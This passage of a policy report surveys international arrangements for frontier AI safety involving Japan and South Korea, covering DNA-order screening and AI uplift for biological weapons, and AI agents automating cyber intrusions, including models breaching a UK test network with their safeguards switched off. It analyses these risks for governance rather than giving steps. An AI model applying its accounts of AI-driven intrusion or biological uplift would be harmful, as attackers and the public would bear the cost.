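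Canada wanted a more permanent body. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to G7 counterparts on 22 September about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He had discussed AI safety with other G20 countries four days earlier. Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested the week before that a body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense. Solomon reported no commitments from his talks. His proposed board would go further than the Financial Stability Board, which does not itself examine banks before they open.

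The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss frontier AI, and France, as chair, issued a non-binding statement summarising the discussion. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement, using the Japanese government's translation. The ministers distinguished risks from a model's unintended behaviour, including loss of control, from deliberate misuse in cyberattacks or in developing chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. They discussed steps that developers could take at every stage, including before release. The chair also recorded a need for members to coordinate in identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them.

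Four existing G7 groups could handle part of that work:

- the Digital and Technology Working Group
- the Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of national cybersecurity agencies
- the Cyber Expert Group of finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors, which also runs exercises
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' side of the G7 under the French presidency

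A dangerous model could concern all four at once. If it could break into banks, the financial supervisors would need technical advice from the cybersecurity agencies, and the foreign ministries might have to speak to the government of the developer's home country. The ministers therefore considered a dedicated high-level group to connect the four, including during serious, fast-moving developments. The group would be the closest thing to an emergency procedure in any of the G7's published plans for frontier AI, but it is only one of several options, and the ministers set no date for deciding.

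The United States takes over the presidency in January 2027. It could create the high-level group, which would have unusual authority because the leading companies are American, or it could decide not to create it. A group chaired by the United States would also find it awkward to discuss a decision like the June order.

South Korea took part in the October meeting only for the second agenda item, protecting young people online, to which France had also invited Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya. Japan could have briefed South Korea at their bilateral talks the next day, but that depended on goodwill, and a briefing would not have let South Korea help design an alert system.

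### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan's main contribution to the G7's work is the Hiroshima AI Process, which it launched in 2023 to develop international rules for generative AI. By the end of that year, the members had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, they agreed to develop a framework for monitoring compliance with the code, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025).

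In practice the framework is a questionnaire. In its first version, developers answered questions under seven headings:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing those risks and securing information
3. publishing facts about their systems
4. governing the organisation and handling incidents
5. marking AI-generated content
6. investing in safety research
7. serving wider human interests

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, publishes the answers on its website. The scheme began in February 2025, and 19 organisations published answers that April. Thirty-one published answers to the second version in October 2026. Seven were Japanese each time, as 春夏冬 points out, so the net increase came entirely from organisations outside Japan.

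Developers decide whether to report and how much detail to give about their own conduct, and nobody, including the OECD, checks that their answers are true. Publication still gives them some reason to be accurate. If a company claims to test for biological misuse, a former employee could contradict it, and gaps are easier to see because all developers answer the same questions. The reporting also costs governments almost nothing. But the answers describe a company's procedures in general, so the Japanese and South Korean governments would not learn from them that someone had just found a way around a particular model's safeguards.

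Countries outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024 for governments that support the aims of the process. South Korea is a member. The group grew from 59 countries and regions in November 2025 to 69 countries and the EU in August 2026. Its members exchange information regularly and have met in person twice. In her message to the second meeting, *広島 AI プロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ* (2026), Japan's Prime Minister Takaichi asked members to go beyond sharing ideas and jointly build an "ecosystem" of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. She emphasised innovation and systems that work across borders, and mentioned security among the risks to minimise.

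The Friends Group is useful for spreading a code of conduct, but it could not safely circulate an unpatched vulnerability among seventy governments. It also cannot require companies in its members' territory to report. A government can join even if no local developer answers the questionnaire, and 春夏冬 doubts that enlarging the group will by itself produce more reports.

In October the G7's digital ministers favoured building on existing work, naming the reporting framework, the International Network, the OECD and the international standards bodies. 春夏冬 argues that this suits Japan, which can bring in a framework it already runs, whereas a new institution would start a contest over design and leadership. This may help explain why Japan has worked hard for international cooperation on AI without campaigning for a new body.

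### The AI summits

The AI summits that began in Britain in November 2023 have been larger and looser than the G7. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including Japan and South Korea, and the EU signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration remains one of the few texts on frontier risk that both the American and Chinese governments have endorsed.

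South Korea co-hosted the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries, again including Japan and South Korea, and the EU signed a leaders' declaration. Ministers from a wider group of countries issued a statement that covered weapons risks, and sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused more on investment and access. Japan and South Korea signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined to.

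India's summit in Delhi in February 2026 continued in that direction. In her *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit* (2026), Japan's prime minister gave the country's full support to India's theme of using AI for inclusive growth and the protection of the planet, and paired innovation with the need to minimise risk. The summits' official titles show how the emphasis moved. The first had "safety" in its name, while the Paris and Delhi meetings were the "Action" and "Impact" summits.

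Summits have no staff, and each host chooses the agenda, but they have produced lasting institutions. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes around the Bletchley meeting, and the International Network came out of the Seoul summit. In July 2026 Takaichi told her AI minister, Onoda Kimi, to arrange quickly with other countries for Japan to host an AI summit soon. A host can invite whom it likes and put a detailed proposal before dozens of leaders. Hosting would therefore give Tokyo its best chance to start something permanent, though it could instead use the summit to promote Japanese robots.

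### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued the Call for Control, which Norway and Finland promoted. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and the list of names. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.

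They also asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds. Convening states this way would meet only part of the need for an emergency procedure, because a capability threshold would not be triggered if an older model's safeguards suddenly failed or a government cut off access overnight.

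Neither Japan nor South Korea signed the call at its launch in September. Singapore was the only signatory from East or South-East Asia. The text remains open to other leaders, so the two may join later, and it would be a mistake to read much into their absence. France, Italy, Britain, the United States and China did not sign at launch either, and France organised its own declaration seven weeks later. The call therefore came mostly from middle powers, including Australia, Canada, Germany and Kenya, which have no direct authority over the American and Chinese companies whose models they want tested.

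### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, in person and by video. The meeting produced a declaration whose signatories committed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to hold everyone who builds or deploys AI responsible according to their role, and to share information about incidents, with early warning systems.

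Some of the declaration's details are new and practical. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Developers promised to build in ways to shut down models under their control, even during training or internal use, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories recognised the risk that users will strip the safeguards from open-weight models, but defended open release for research. They set no shared limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the declaration but Google and Meta did not, and that the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as too weak.

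The declaration is weakest on who would do the work. The signatories called rapid alert systems "essential", but on how governments and companies would exchange reports, they committed only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They named no secretariat, set no date to meet again, and gave Japanese officials no new contact for reporting a dangerous model.

Takaichi joined the meeting online. According to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she said that advanced AI posed new security challenges, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and that cooperation was essential because their effects crossed borders. She repeated Japan's wish to host a summit and linked it to Tokyo's policy of a free and open Indo-Pacific. Jiji Press does not mention whether she signed.

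Official lists of the countries supporting the 2026 Paris declaration on AI safety and security differ on whether Japan is included. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026), published a day later, reported that Japanese Prime Minister Takaichi had not signed.

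Japan may have added its name after the first version was published, which would explain most of the discrepancies. The Canadian government noted that the declaration was still open and that its list was changing. The Dutch text also includes "verification" among the priorities, as does the French host's own version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but the Canadian text does not. This suggests the Dutch government had a later draft. However, the Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list, so a clerical mix-up is also possible. Japan's signature remains uncertain until its government confirms its position. South Korea is on neither list.

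Neither government appears to have given public reasons for staying out of either declaration, so any explanation is informed guesswork. Dependence on Washington is one plausible reason. Both countries need American goodwill for access to models, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting without signing. Japan may also prefer to build on the Hiroshima process. Dislike of regulation is a weaker explanation for South Korea's absence, because its own AI law, in force since January 2026, already places safety duties on developers of the largest models. South Korea may have seen little benefit in signing another voluntary text.

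### South-East Asia and the United Nations

The ten South-East Asian states that then made up ASEAN began planning a regional AI safety network, which their leaders endorsed as the ASEAN AI Safety Network at a summit in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. Malaysia offered to host its secretariat. Japan and South Korea are outside ASEAN but have long-standing partnerships with it. Most of the network's members have no testing institute comparable to Singapore's, so its first task is to build expertise and common guidance.

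The ASEAN network could not yet evaluate a frontier model on its own, but its members have agreed to a permanent structure despite large differences in wealth and political system. Japan and South Korea have more specialists and more money, but have not agreed to a permanent structure for AI between themselves. ASEAN already had regular summits and a tradition of creating regional bodies, which makes a new one easier to add.

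The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states, including Japan, South Korea, the United States and China. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of forty experts, and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The dialogue covers only non-military uses of AI and cannot impose rules. It gives smaller countries a voice that they lack in the G7, and the panel's reports could provide a common account of the evidence. But an annual meeting open to almost every government is unsuitable for sharing confidential test results and too infrequent for responding to an emergency.

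### How the wider groups fare on the five tests

The table applies the tests of a standing body and adds where Japan and South Korea stand in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Fixed membership | Written mandate | Scheduled meetings | Own staff | Emergency procedure | Japan and South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Yes | Yes, for scientific cooperation | Regular, no published fixed calendar | No separate staff; Britain coordinates | None published | Both are founding members |
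| G7 work on frontier AI | Yes | Summit and ministerial texts | Yes, under each presidency | No | High-level group is only an option | Japan is a member; South Korea attends by invitation |
| Hiroshima AI Process | Friends Group known but growing | Principles and code of conduct | Regular exchanges | Japanese ministry and OECD staff | None | Japan leads; South Korea is in the Friends Group |
| AI summits | No | A new declaration each time | Roughly yearly, if a host comes forward | No | None | Both signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris |
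| Call for Control | Open | A call to others to act | None announced | No | Proposed for a future institution | Neither at launch |
| Paris Call | Open | Three commitments | None announced | No | Alert systems promised, none set up | Japan unclear; South Korea not listed |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Yes, ASEAN states | Leaders' declaration | Through ASEAN | Secretariat planned in Malaysia | None known | Neither is a member |
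| UN Global Dialogue | Yes, all UN members | General Assembly resolution | Yes, annual | UN staff support it | None | Both may take part |

The International Network's specialists can tell whether a test result is alarming, but they lack the G7 ministers' authority to order a bank to disconnect its systems or ask an ally to explain an export ban. The ministers need specialists to tell them when to take such steps. The proposed high-level group would help only if those specialists could reach it quickly, and the ministers' statement leaves that to be decided later.

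South Korea could supply test results through the network but would still have no part in the G7's decision about what to do with them. Taiwan belongs to none of the eight arrangements, so it could neither supply the results nor count on receiving them.

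## Biological risk: what a standing body would need to do

Governments had treaties, export lists and emergency rules for biological weapons long before they worried about AI. A standing body would therefore have less to build here, but it would have to connect officials who rarely deal with one another. In Japan, for example, one institute evaluates AI models, the economy ministry licenses exports of certain DNA, and the health authorities watch for outbreaks.

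At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including Japan and South Korea, and an EU representative agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It counts as a severe risk a model's ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The ministers did not define "meaningfully". They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk becomes severe and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit in February 2025, but that summit produced no agreed threshold. China attended the ministers' session in Seoul but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024).

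### Uplift to novices and uplift to experts

AI could raise biological risk mainly by making expertise easier to obtain. A general-purpose model can explain published research, help to plan an experiment and suggest why one failed. Specialised design tools, trained on biological data, can propose proteins or genetic sequences that do not occur in nature. Neither kind of tool makes anything physical, so a person still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. This is why many existing controls apply when someone obtains the materials.

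Uplift to novices would let untrained people do what trained people can already do. More people could then cause harm, probably with known agents. Uplift to experts would help them work faster or make something new. There are far fewer experts, but the worst harm they could cause is greater. An expert may also work at a respectable laboratory, so a supplier that checks customers' credentials would find nothing wrong.

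*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of tool: those that predict the structure of existing proteins, those that generate new sequences, and models that can design whole genetic systems. Structure-prediction tools mostly help people understand existing biology. The other two types pose a more direct problem for controls that rely on lists of known threats.

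### Evidence on uplift

The best public evidence on novices comes from a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks without coaching. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that imitates making a virus from its genetic code, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

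Four people in the model group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The model group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced success, to 2.62.

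The trial could have missed a real benefit to novices. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is better evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, at least for these models and these users. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. But 40% of the model group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and more practised users might have got more help from the models. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

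The models are also out of date. Participants mostly used models released by June 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

There is no public trial of similar size with experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists get more from a model because they can recognise wrong answers and ask precise questions. Zakaria and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used AI to design working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Such work shows that the tools help experts with legitimate science, but it does not measure how much they would help an expert build a weapon. A direct trial of that would be hard to justify.

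Developers report their own judgements in system cards, which they publish with new models to describe their tests. Anthropic uses two biological thresholds, which roughly match the two kinds of uplift. The lower one concerns help with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the higher one help with novel kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

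These judgements conflict with the trial less than they seem to. The trial measured what average novices achieved with models from 2025, while a system card records a developer's decision about how much protection a newer model needs. A cautious developer will add protection before anyone has demonstrated harm. The weakness of system cards as evidence is that the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. Officials in Tokyo and Seoul can read the published conclusion, but the details they would need to check it are often too dangerous to publish.

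### The treaty, the export club and the health rules

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production, acquisition and transfer of biological weapons. It has no verification system. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. Members are supposed to share information about their laboratories each year, but many send nothing. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. The treaty's support unit in Geneva has only a few staff.

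The convention also requires members to prevent biological weapons activity on their own territory, but leaves the method to them. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian and Berman, 2026) discusses checks on DNA orders as one effective control measure. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the convention has no operational rules for such checks or for biological design with AI.

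Governments have left the treaty so thin partly because most armies never found biological weapons very useful. *Voluntary Weapons Control* (van der Kley, 2026) argues that states therefore have little interest in regulating the new technologies, which private companies overwhelmingly control. The argument is weaker for terrorist groups, which may not care whether a disease spreads back to their own side.

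The Australia Group, which covers trade, is an informal club of 42 countries and the EU. Australia convened it in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with imported materials. Members agree on common lists of pathogens, toxins, genetic material and equipment, and each requires its own exporters to get a licence for them. They meet every year and decide by consensus, without a treaty. If one member refuses a licence, it tells the others, and they undertake not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it first. This rule stops a buyer who is refused in one member country from simply trying another, and it works even though governments have no legal duty to follow it.

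The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations cover natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. A government must notify the organisation within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency, and keep a contact point that others can reach at any hour. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to an emergency procedure, but it starts only once there is a disease event to assess. The United States, home to most frontier AI developers, left the organisation in January 2026.

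| Regime | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Party since 1982 | Party since 1987 | Ratified in 1973 and says it still complies, but the UN does not count it as a party |
| Australia Group | Founding member | Member since 1996 | Not a member; its export list follows the group's |
| WHO health regulations | Party | Party | Outside the organisation |
| Screening of DNA orders | No published general duty | No published general duty | No published general duty |

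### Screening of DNA orders

Scientists who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company, which screens the order before shipping. Software compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a specialist looks at any close match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense, keeps a record, and may refuse the order or report it.

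Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, according to Zakaria and colleagues. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. The most established scheme is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose member companies voluntarily follow a common protocol. ISO's technical standard *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis* (2024) also includes biosecurity requirements for companies that make genes and longer pieces of DNA, but no country has to adopt it.

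Western governments are moving slowly towards compulsory rules. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe an EU proposal with fines of up to 5% of a supplier's worldwide revenue, which they expect the EU to adopt in 2027. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. A New Zealand bill has stalled over an unrelated argument about genetically modified organisms. In the United States, the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, but the 90-day deadline passed without one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. Namdeo and Ameneiros (2026), in *India’s DNA synthesis landscape*, still described the American policy as under development in October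 2026.

Mehta and Hopkins's list of screening policies outside the United States does not include Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, and none of the three seems to have published a general requirement to screen. This account may be incomplete, because the Asia Centre for Health Security at the National University of Singapore is still mapping the region's rules. All three governments have controls on dangerous genetic material, but these apply at stages other than screening.

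Japan's main control is on exports. A laboratory needs the economy ministry's permission before it sends DNA with certain sequences abroad. The gene bank at the national research institute RIKEN sends 200 to 300 samples abroad every year, but its head, Miwa Yoshihiro, barely knew of the rule before taking over in 2020, according to Miwa's *バイオ研究現場の安全保障貿易上の問題点* (2026). Miwa suspects that many biologists would not recognise the names of the listed microbes, and so could use a fragment of one without realising it. Training has improved since then, but a rule that relies on the sender to recognise the material is weaker than one that has a supplier check every order automatically.

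Japanese laboratories buy synthetic DNA from domestic suppliers such as Fasmac and from foreign ones. Twist Bioscience, an American supplier that sells in Japan, attests on its Japanese website that it meets all the requirements of the US framework. This is useful protection, but it means part of Japan's safety depends on a policy that the US government is rewriting. The Japanese government has known about the risk for some time. A fiscal 2021 survey by Mizuho Research & Technologies for the economy ministry listed the production of more harmful biological weapons among the possible misuses of DNA synthesis machines.

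South Korea recently had an opportunity to legislate with its Synthetic Biology Promotion Act, which came into force on 23 April 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Synthetic Biology Promotion Act Enforced* describes five-year plans, automated public laboratories and shared research data. The science ministry will also write safety guidelines for research and monitor the institutions that do it. The article does not mention DNA orders. South Korea's domestic DNA suppliers include Macrogen and Bioneer, which takes orders for custom genes through its website. The new guidelines might be the easiest place to require screening of DNA orders, since the ministry could add the requirement without returning to the National Assembly.

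Taiwan's health authorities control imports and exports of infectious biological material. Taiwan CDC (2025), the disease control agency, reminded institutions in March 2025 that they need a permit for either. The agency's list covers live microbes and the DNA, RNA and proteins of listed pathogens, and only institutions can apply. The health ministry amended the regulations on 30 April 2026, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Education (2026). An institution that orders a listed pathogen's DNA from an American supplier should therefore need a permit. It would not need an import permit to order the same DNA from a local company such as Genomics BioSci & Tech, although Taiwan has separate rules for laboratories that hold dangerous material.

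Namdeo and Ameneiros found this weakness in India, where export licensing is the main enforceable control and nobody has to screen domestic orders. The weakness is probably common wherever governments relied on export controls to regulate synthetic DNA.

### Common screening rules

If one country screens DNA orders and its neighbour does not, a customer whom the first country's suppliers refuse can try the second. The careful suppliers also lose business, because screening costs money and delays delivery. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, and expect suppliers in the stricter countries to gain experience while the others fall further behind. In East Asia, one such neighbour is China, which has no national screening requirement. Namdeo and Ameneiros count 77 Chinese companies that make custom DNA, second only to 111 in the United States. Some large Chinese suppliers, including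 BGI, belong to the international consortium and say they screen.

A rule that covered only suppliers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would therefore leave a large gap. The three could achieve more by regulating purchases. If their public funders paid only for DNA from suppliers that screen, wherever those suppliers were based, a Chinese or Indian company would have to screen to keep its grant-funded customers. The rule would not directly cover terrorists, who would not be buying with public grants, but a company that has built a screening system for grant-funded customers can easily use it on all its orders. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30–40% of the world market, and think American rules could affect about half of all orders. The three East Asian buyers have less market power, but could add to that pressure by adopting compatible rules.

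A standing body would have three jobs. First, it would agree on a minimum rule and a common starting date, so that no government feared putting its own suppliers at a disadvantage. Second, it would arrange for somebody to test whether suppliers screen orders. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025) identifies the lack of an agreed way to verify this as a central problem. In one test that Zakaria and colleagues cite, 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of 13 consortium members, shipped material from a dangerous historical virus to an invented organisation with no laboratory. Third, it would circulate refusals, so that a supplier in Busan could learn that one in Osaka had turned the same customer away.

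Existing bodies could take on much of this. ISO already has a standard, so the three governments need not write another. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, offers a free screening tool that would help small suppliers, since the rules might otherwise favour their larger competitors. The Australia Group's practice of sharing refused licences is the obvious model for sharing refused orders. But the group deals with governments and exports, while most refusals would come from companies and many would concern domestic customers. Companies would also need legal protection before they passed on a customer's name. No existing body in the region is responsible for sharing refused orders, and the work is routine enough to need permanent staff.

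### Shared thresholds for alarm

Governments also need to agree in advance on what test results should worry them. Developers set one threshold for models that help novices with known agents and another for models that help experts with novel ones, which is a sensible starting point. Governments should act on much weaker evidence for the second threshold, because the possible harm is greater and a direct trial is very difficult.

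Using a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimate, with wide uncertainty, that success on the core sequence increases by a factor of about 1.3. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, that means roughly two more successes for every hundred people who try. Whether this is alarming depends on how many people would try and how much harm each could do, neither of which a laboratory trial measures. Governments that accept the result could therefore reasonably disagree about how to respond.

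Trials are also slow. This one held its last session in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. A workable system would probably use quick tests to flag possible risks and occasional trials to check whether those tests predict how much models help people. Hong and colleagues found that models which scored well on biology questions gave novices only modest help, so test scores alone would tend to produce false alarms, and ministries would stop responding if there were too many.

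The testing institutes in the International Network are best placed to define the thresholds, since the Seoul ministers already expected them to work together on testing guidelines. The institutes cannot decide what a government should do when a model crosses a threshold, so ministers would have to settle that beforehand. They could agree, for example, that the institutes must brief health officials within a day and that suppliers must examine certain orders more closely. The 27 countries at Seoul set out to agree on thresholds but missed their own target date. A smaller group might do better, particularly if it started with an interim figure and expected to revise it.

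### A confidential channel for test results

A detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous task could itself be dangerous, so somebody has to decide who may read it. The Seoul ministers planned for their institutes to share best practices and evaluation datasets "as appropriate". Those datasets contain the questions put to models, and the ministers did not promise to share the answers that a particular model gave.

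Very few people need to see the model's actual output, and they could read it on the premises of whoever holds it. A health ministry needs to know that a model has crossed a threshold, roughly what kind of agent is involved and how widely the model is available. A foreign testing institute needs the method and the scores to judge whether the test was good. The trial by Hong and colleagues offers a small precedent for deciding what to disclose, since a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed the risks of publishing it and authorised publication.

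The written agreement would have to specify who may see each kind of result, forbid them to pass it to a third government without consent, and set out what happens after a leak. The International Network has suitable specialists but has published no such agreement. The Australia Group has exchanged sensitive information for decades, but through export officials who do not test models. The military intelligence agreement between Japan and South Korea shows that they can protect each other's information, but it would not cover results from civilian institutes unless a defence ministry classified them. The simplest solution may be a confidentiality agreement among the International Network members that want one. It would not need a new organisation, but somebody would have to administer it and check that members complied.

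None of this helps if the results never leave the United States. Even under memoranda like those Japan's institute has signed with Anthropic and OpenAI, a company can attach conditions to what it hands over. Governments that jointly asked for the right to share results among themselves would have more bargaining power than an institute asking alone.

### A link to outbreak detection

None of the regimes described here requires an AI developer or a testing institute to tell health authorities that a model has become dangerous. The health regulations cover disease events, which do not include worrying test scores. A standing body could close this gap with little effort by keeping a list of contacts in the national disease agencies and agreeing on what would prompt a call. In the three democracies, those agencies are the Japan Institute for Health Security, the Korea Disease Control and Prevention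 Agency and Taiwan CDC.

An early warning would let a disease agency watch for unusual clusters of illness, check its stocks of tests and make sure laboratories could identify the pathogens involved. The agency would have to do this quietly, because a public warning about a specific pathogen might give someone the idea of using it.

Information should also flow from developers to investigators. Investigators who suspected that an outbreak was deliberate might want to know whether anyone had asked a model about the agent, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers may have records. An investigator in Seoul would have to request them from a company in California, and the ordinary legal process for getting evidence from abroad can take months. Governments and developers could agree beforehand on who may make an urgent request and what proof of need it requires. The developer would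 have no such records if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

A standing body should not build its own disease surveillance. The World Health Organization already collects reports from almost every country, and the health ministers of China, Japan and South Korea have met regularly since 2007 to discuss outbreaks. Both could receive a warning about an AI model but lack the specialists to judge whether the warning is credible. Taiwan takes part in neither, so its disease agency would need direct contact with the standing body.

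## Cyber risk: what a standing body would need to do

Biological attacks with AI are still hypothetical, but by the autumn of 2026 attackers appeared to be using AI agents against companies in Japan and South Korea. Cyber defenders also already have better international connections than health officials. The national teams that handle computer break-ins routinely contact each other, and Taiwan's teams belong to the same regional association as those of Japan, South Korea and China. But that association deals with attacks and software flaws, and its members have no assured way to learn what the next AI model will be able to do.

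### How AI agents change attack and defence

An AI agent is a model with software that lets it act. It can send a command to a computer, read the reply and choose its next step. In a typical break-in, the attacker finds a vulnerability (a flaw in a program), writes code to use it (an exploit), and moves from the first computer towards valuable data or controls. Skilled people can do all this, but there are few of them and they have to rest. Someone with an agent can try many targets at once and leave it running for days, because a failed attempt uses only a little computing time.

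When a software company issues a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions, work out what the patch repairs, and attack anyone who has not installed it. The security firm Mandiant put the average gap between a patch and the first known attack at 63 days in 2018–19 and five days in 2023, before AI agents could do much of this work. Agents that write exploits could cut the gap to hours, which would leave an organisation that installs patches once a month exposed for most of the month.

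Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers took software written for authorised security testing and ran it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency found that this made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploited no new weaknesses.

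The evidence on how much attacks have increased is somewhat inconsistent. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as late as 3 November, experts had seen record patching but no corresponding rise in exploitation. Victims often discover break-ins weeks afterwards, so the later statement is probably better informed. That statement also concerns AI-assisted attacks, which could rise even if total attacks did not.

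Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. But Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, thinks attackers have the advantage for now because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses very little if an agent crashes a server, but a hospital that lets an agent change its systems could lose its patient records, so somebody has to check and approve each change.

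### Tests on a simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a range representing a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

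OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a UK cyber test range, in all twelve attempts without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute testing them had not seen on its ranges before.

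Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test conditions favoured the models in three ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that would normally refuse such requests, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing security team probably matters most, because a good one might notice an intruder during fifteen hours of activity, though many companies have nobody watching at night. The results are strong evidence that the models can find their own way through a well-built network, but weaker evidence about how often they would succeed against an alert defender.

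### Japan's test of attack code

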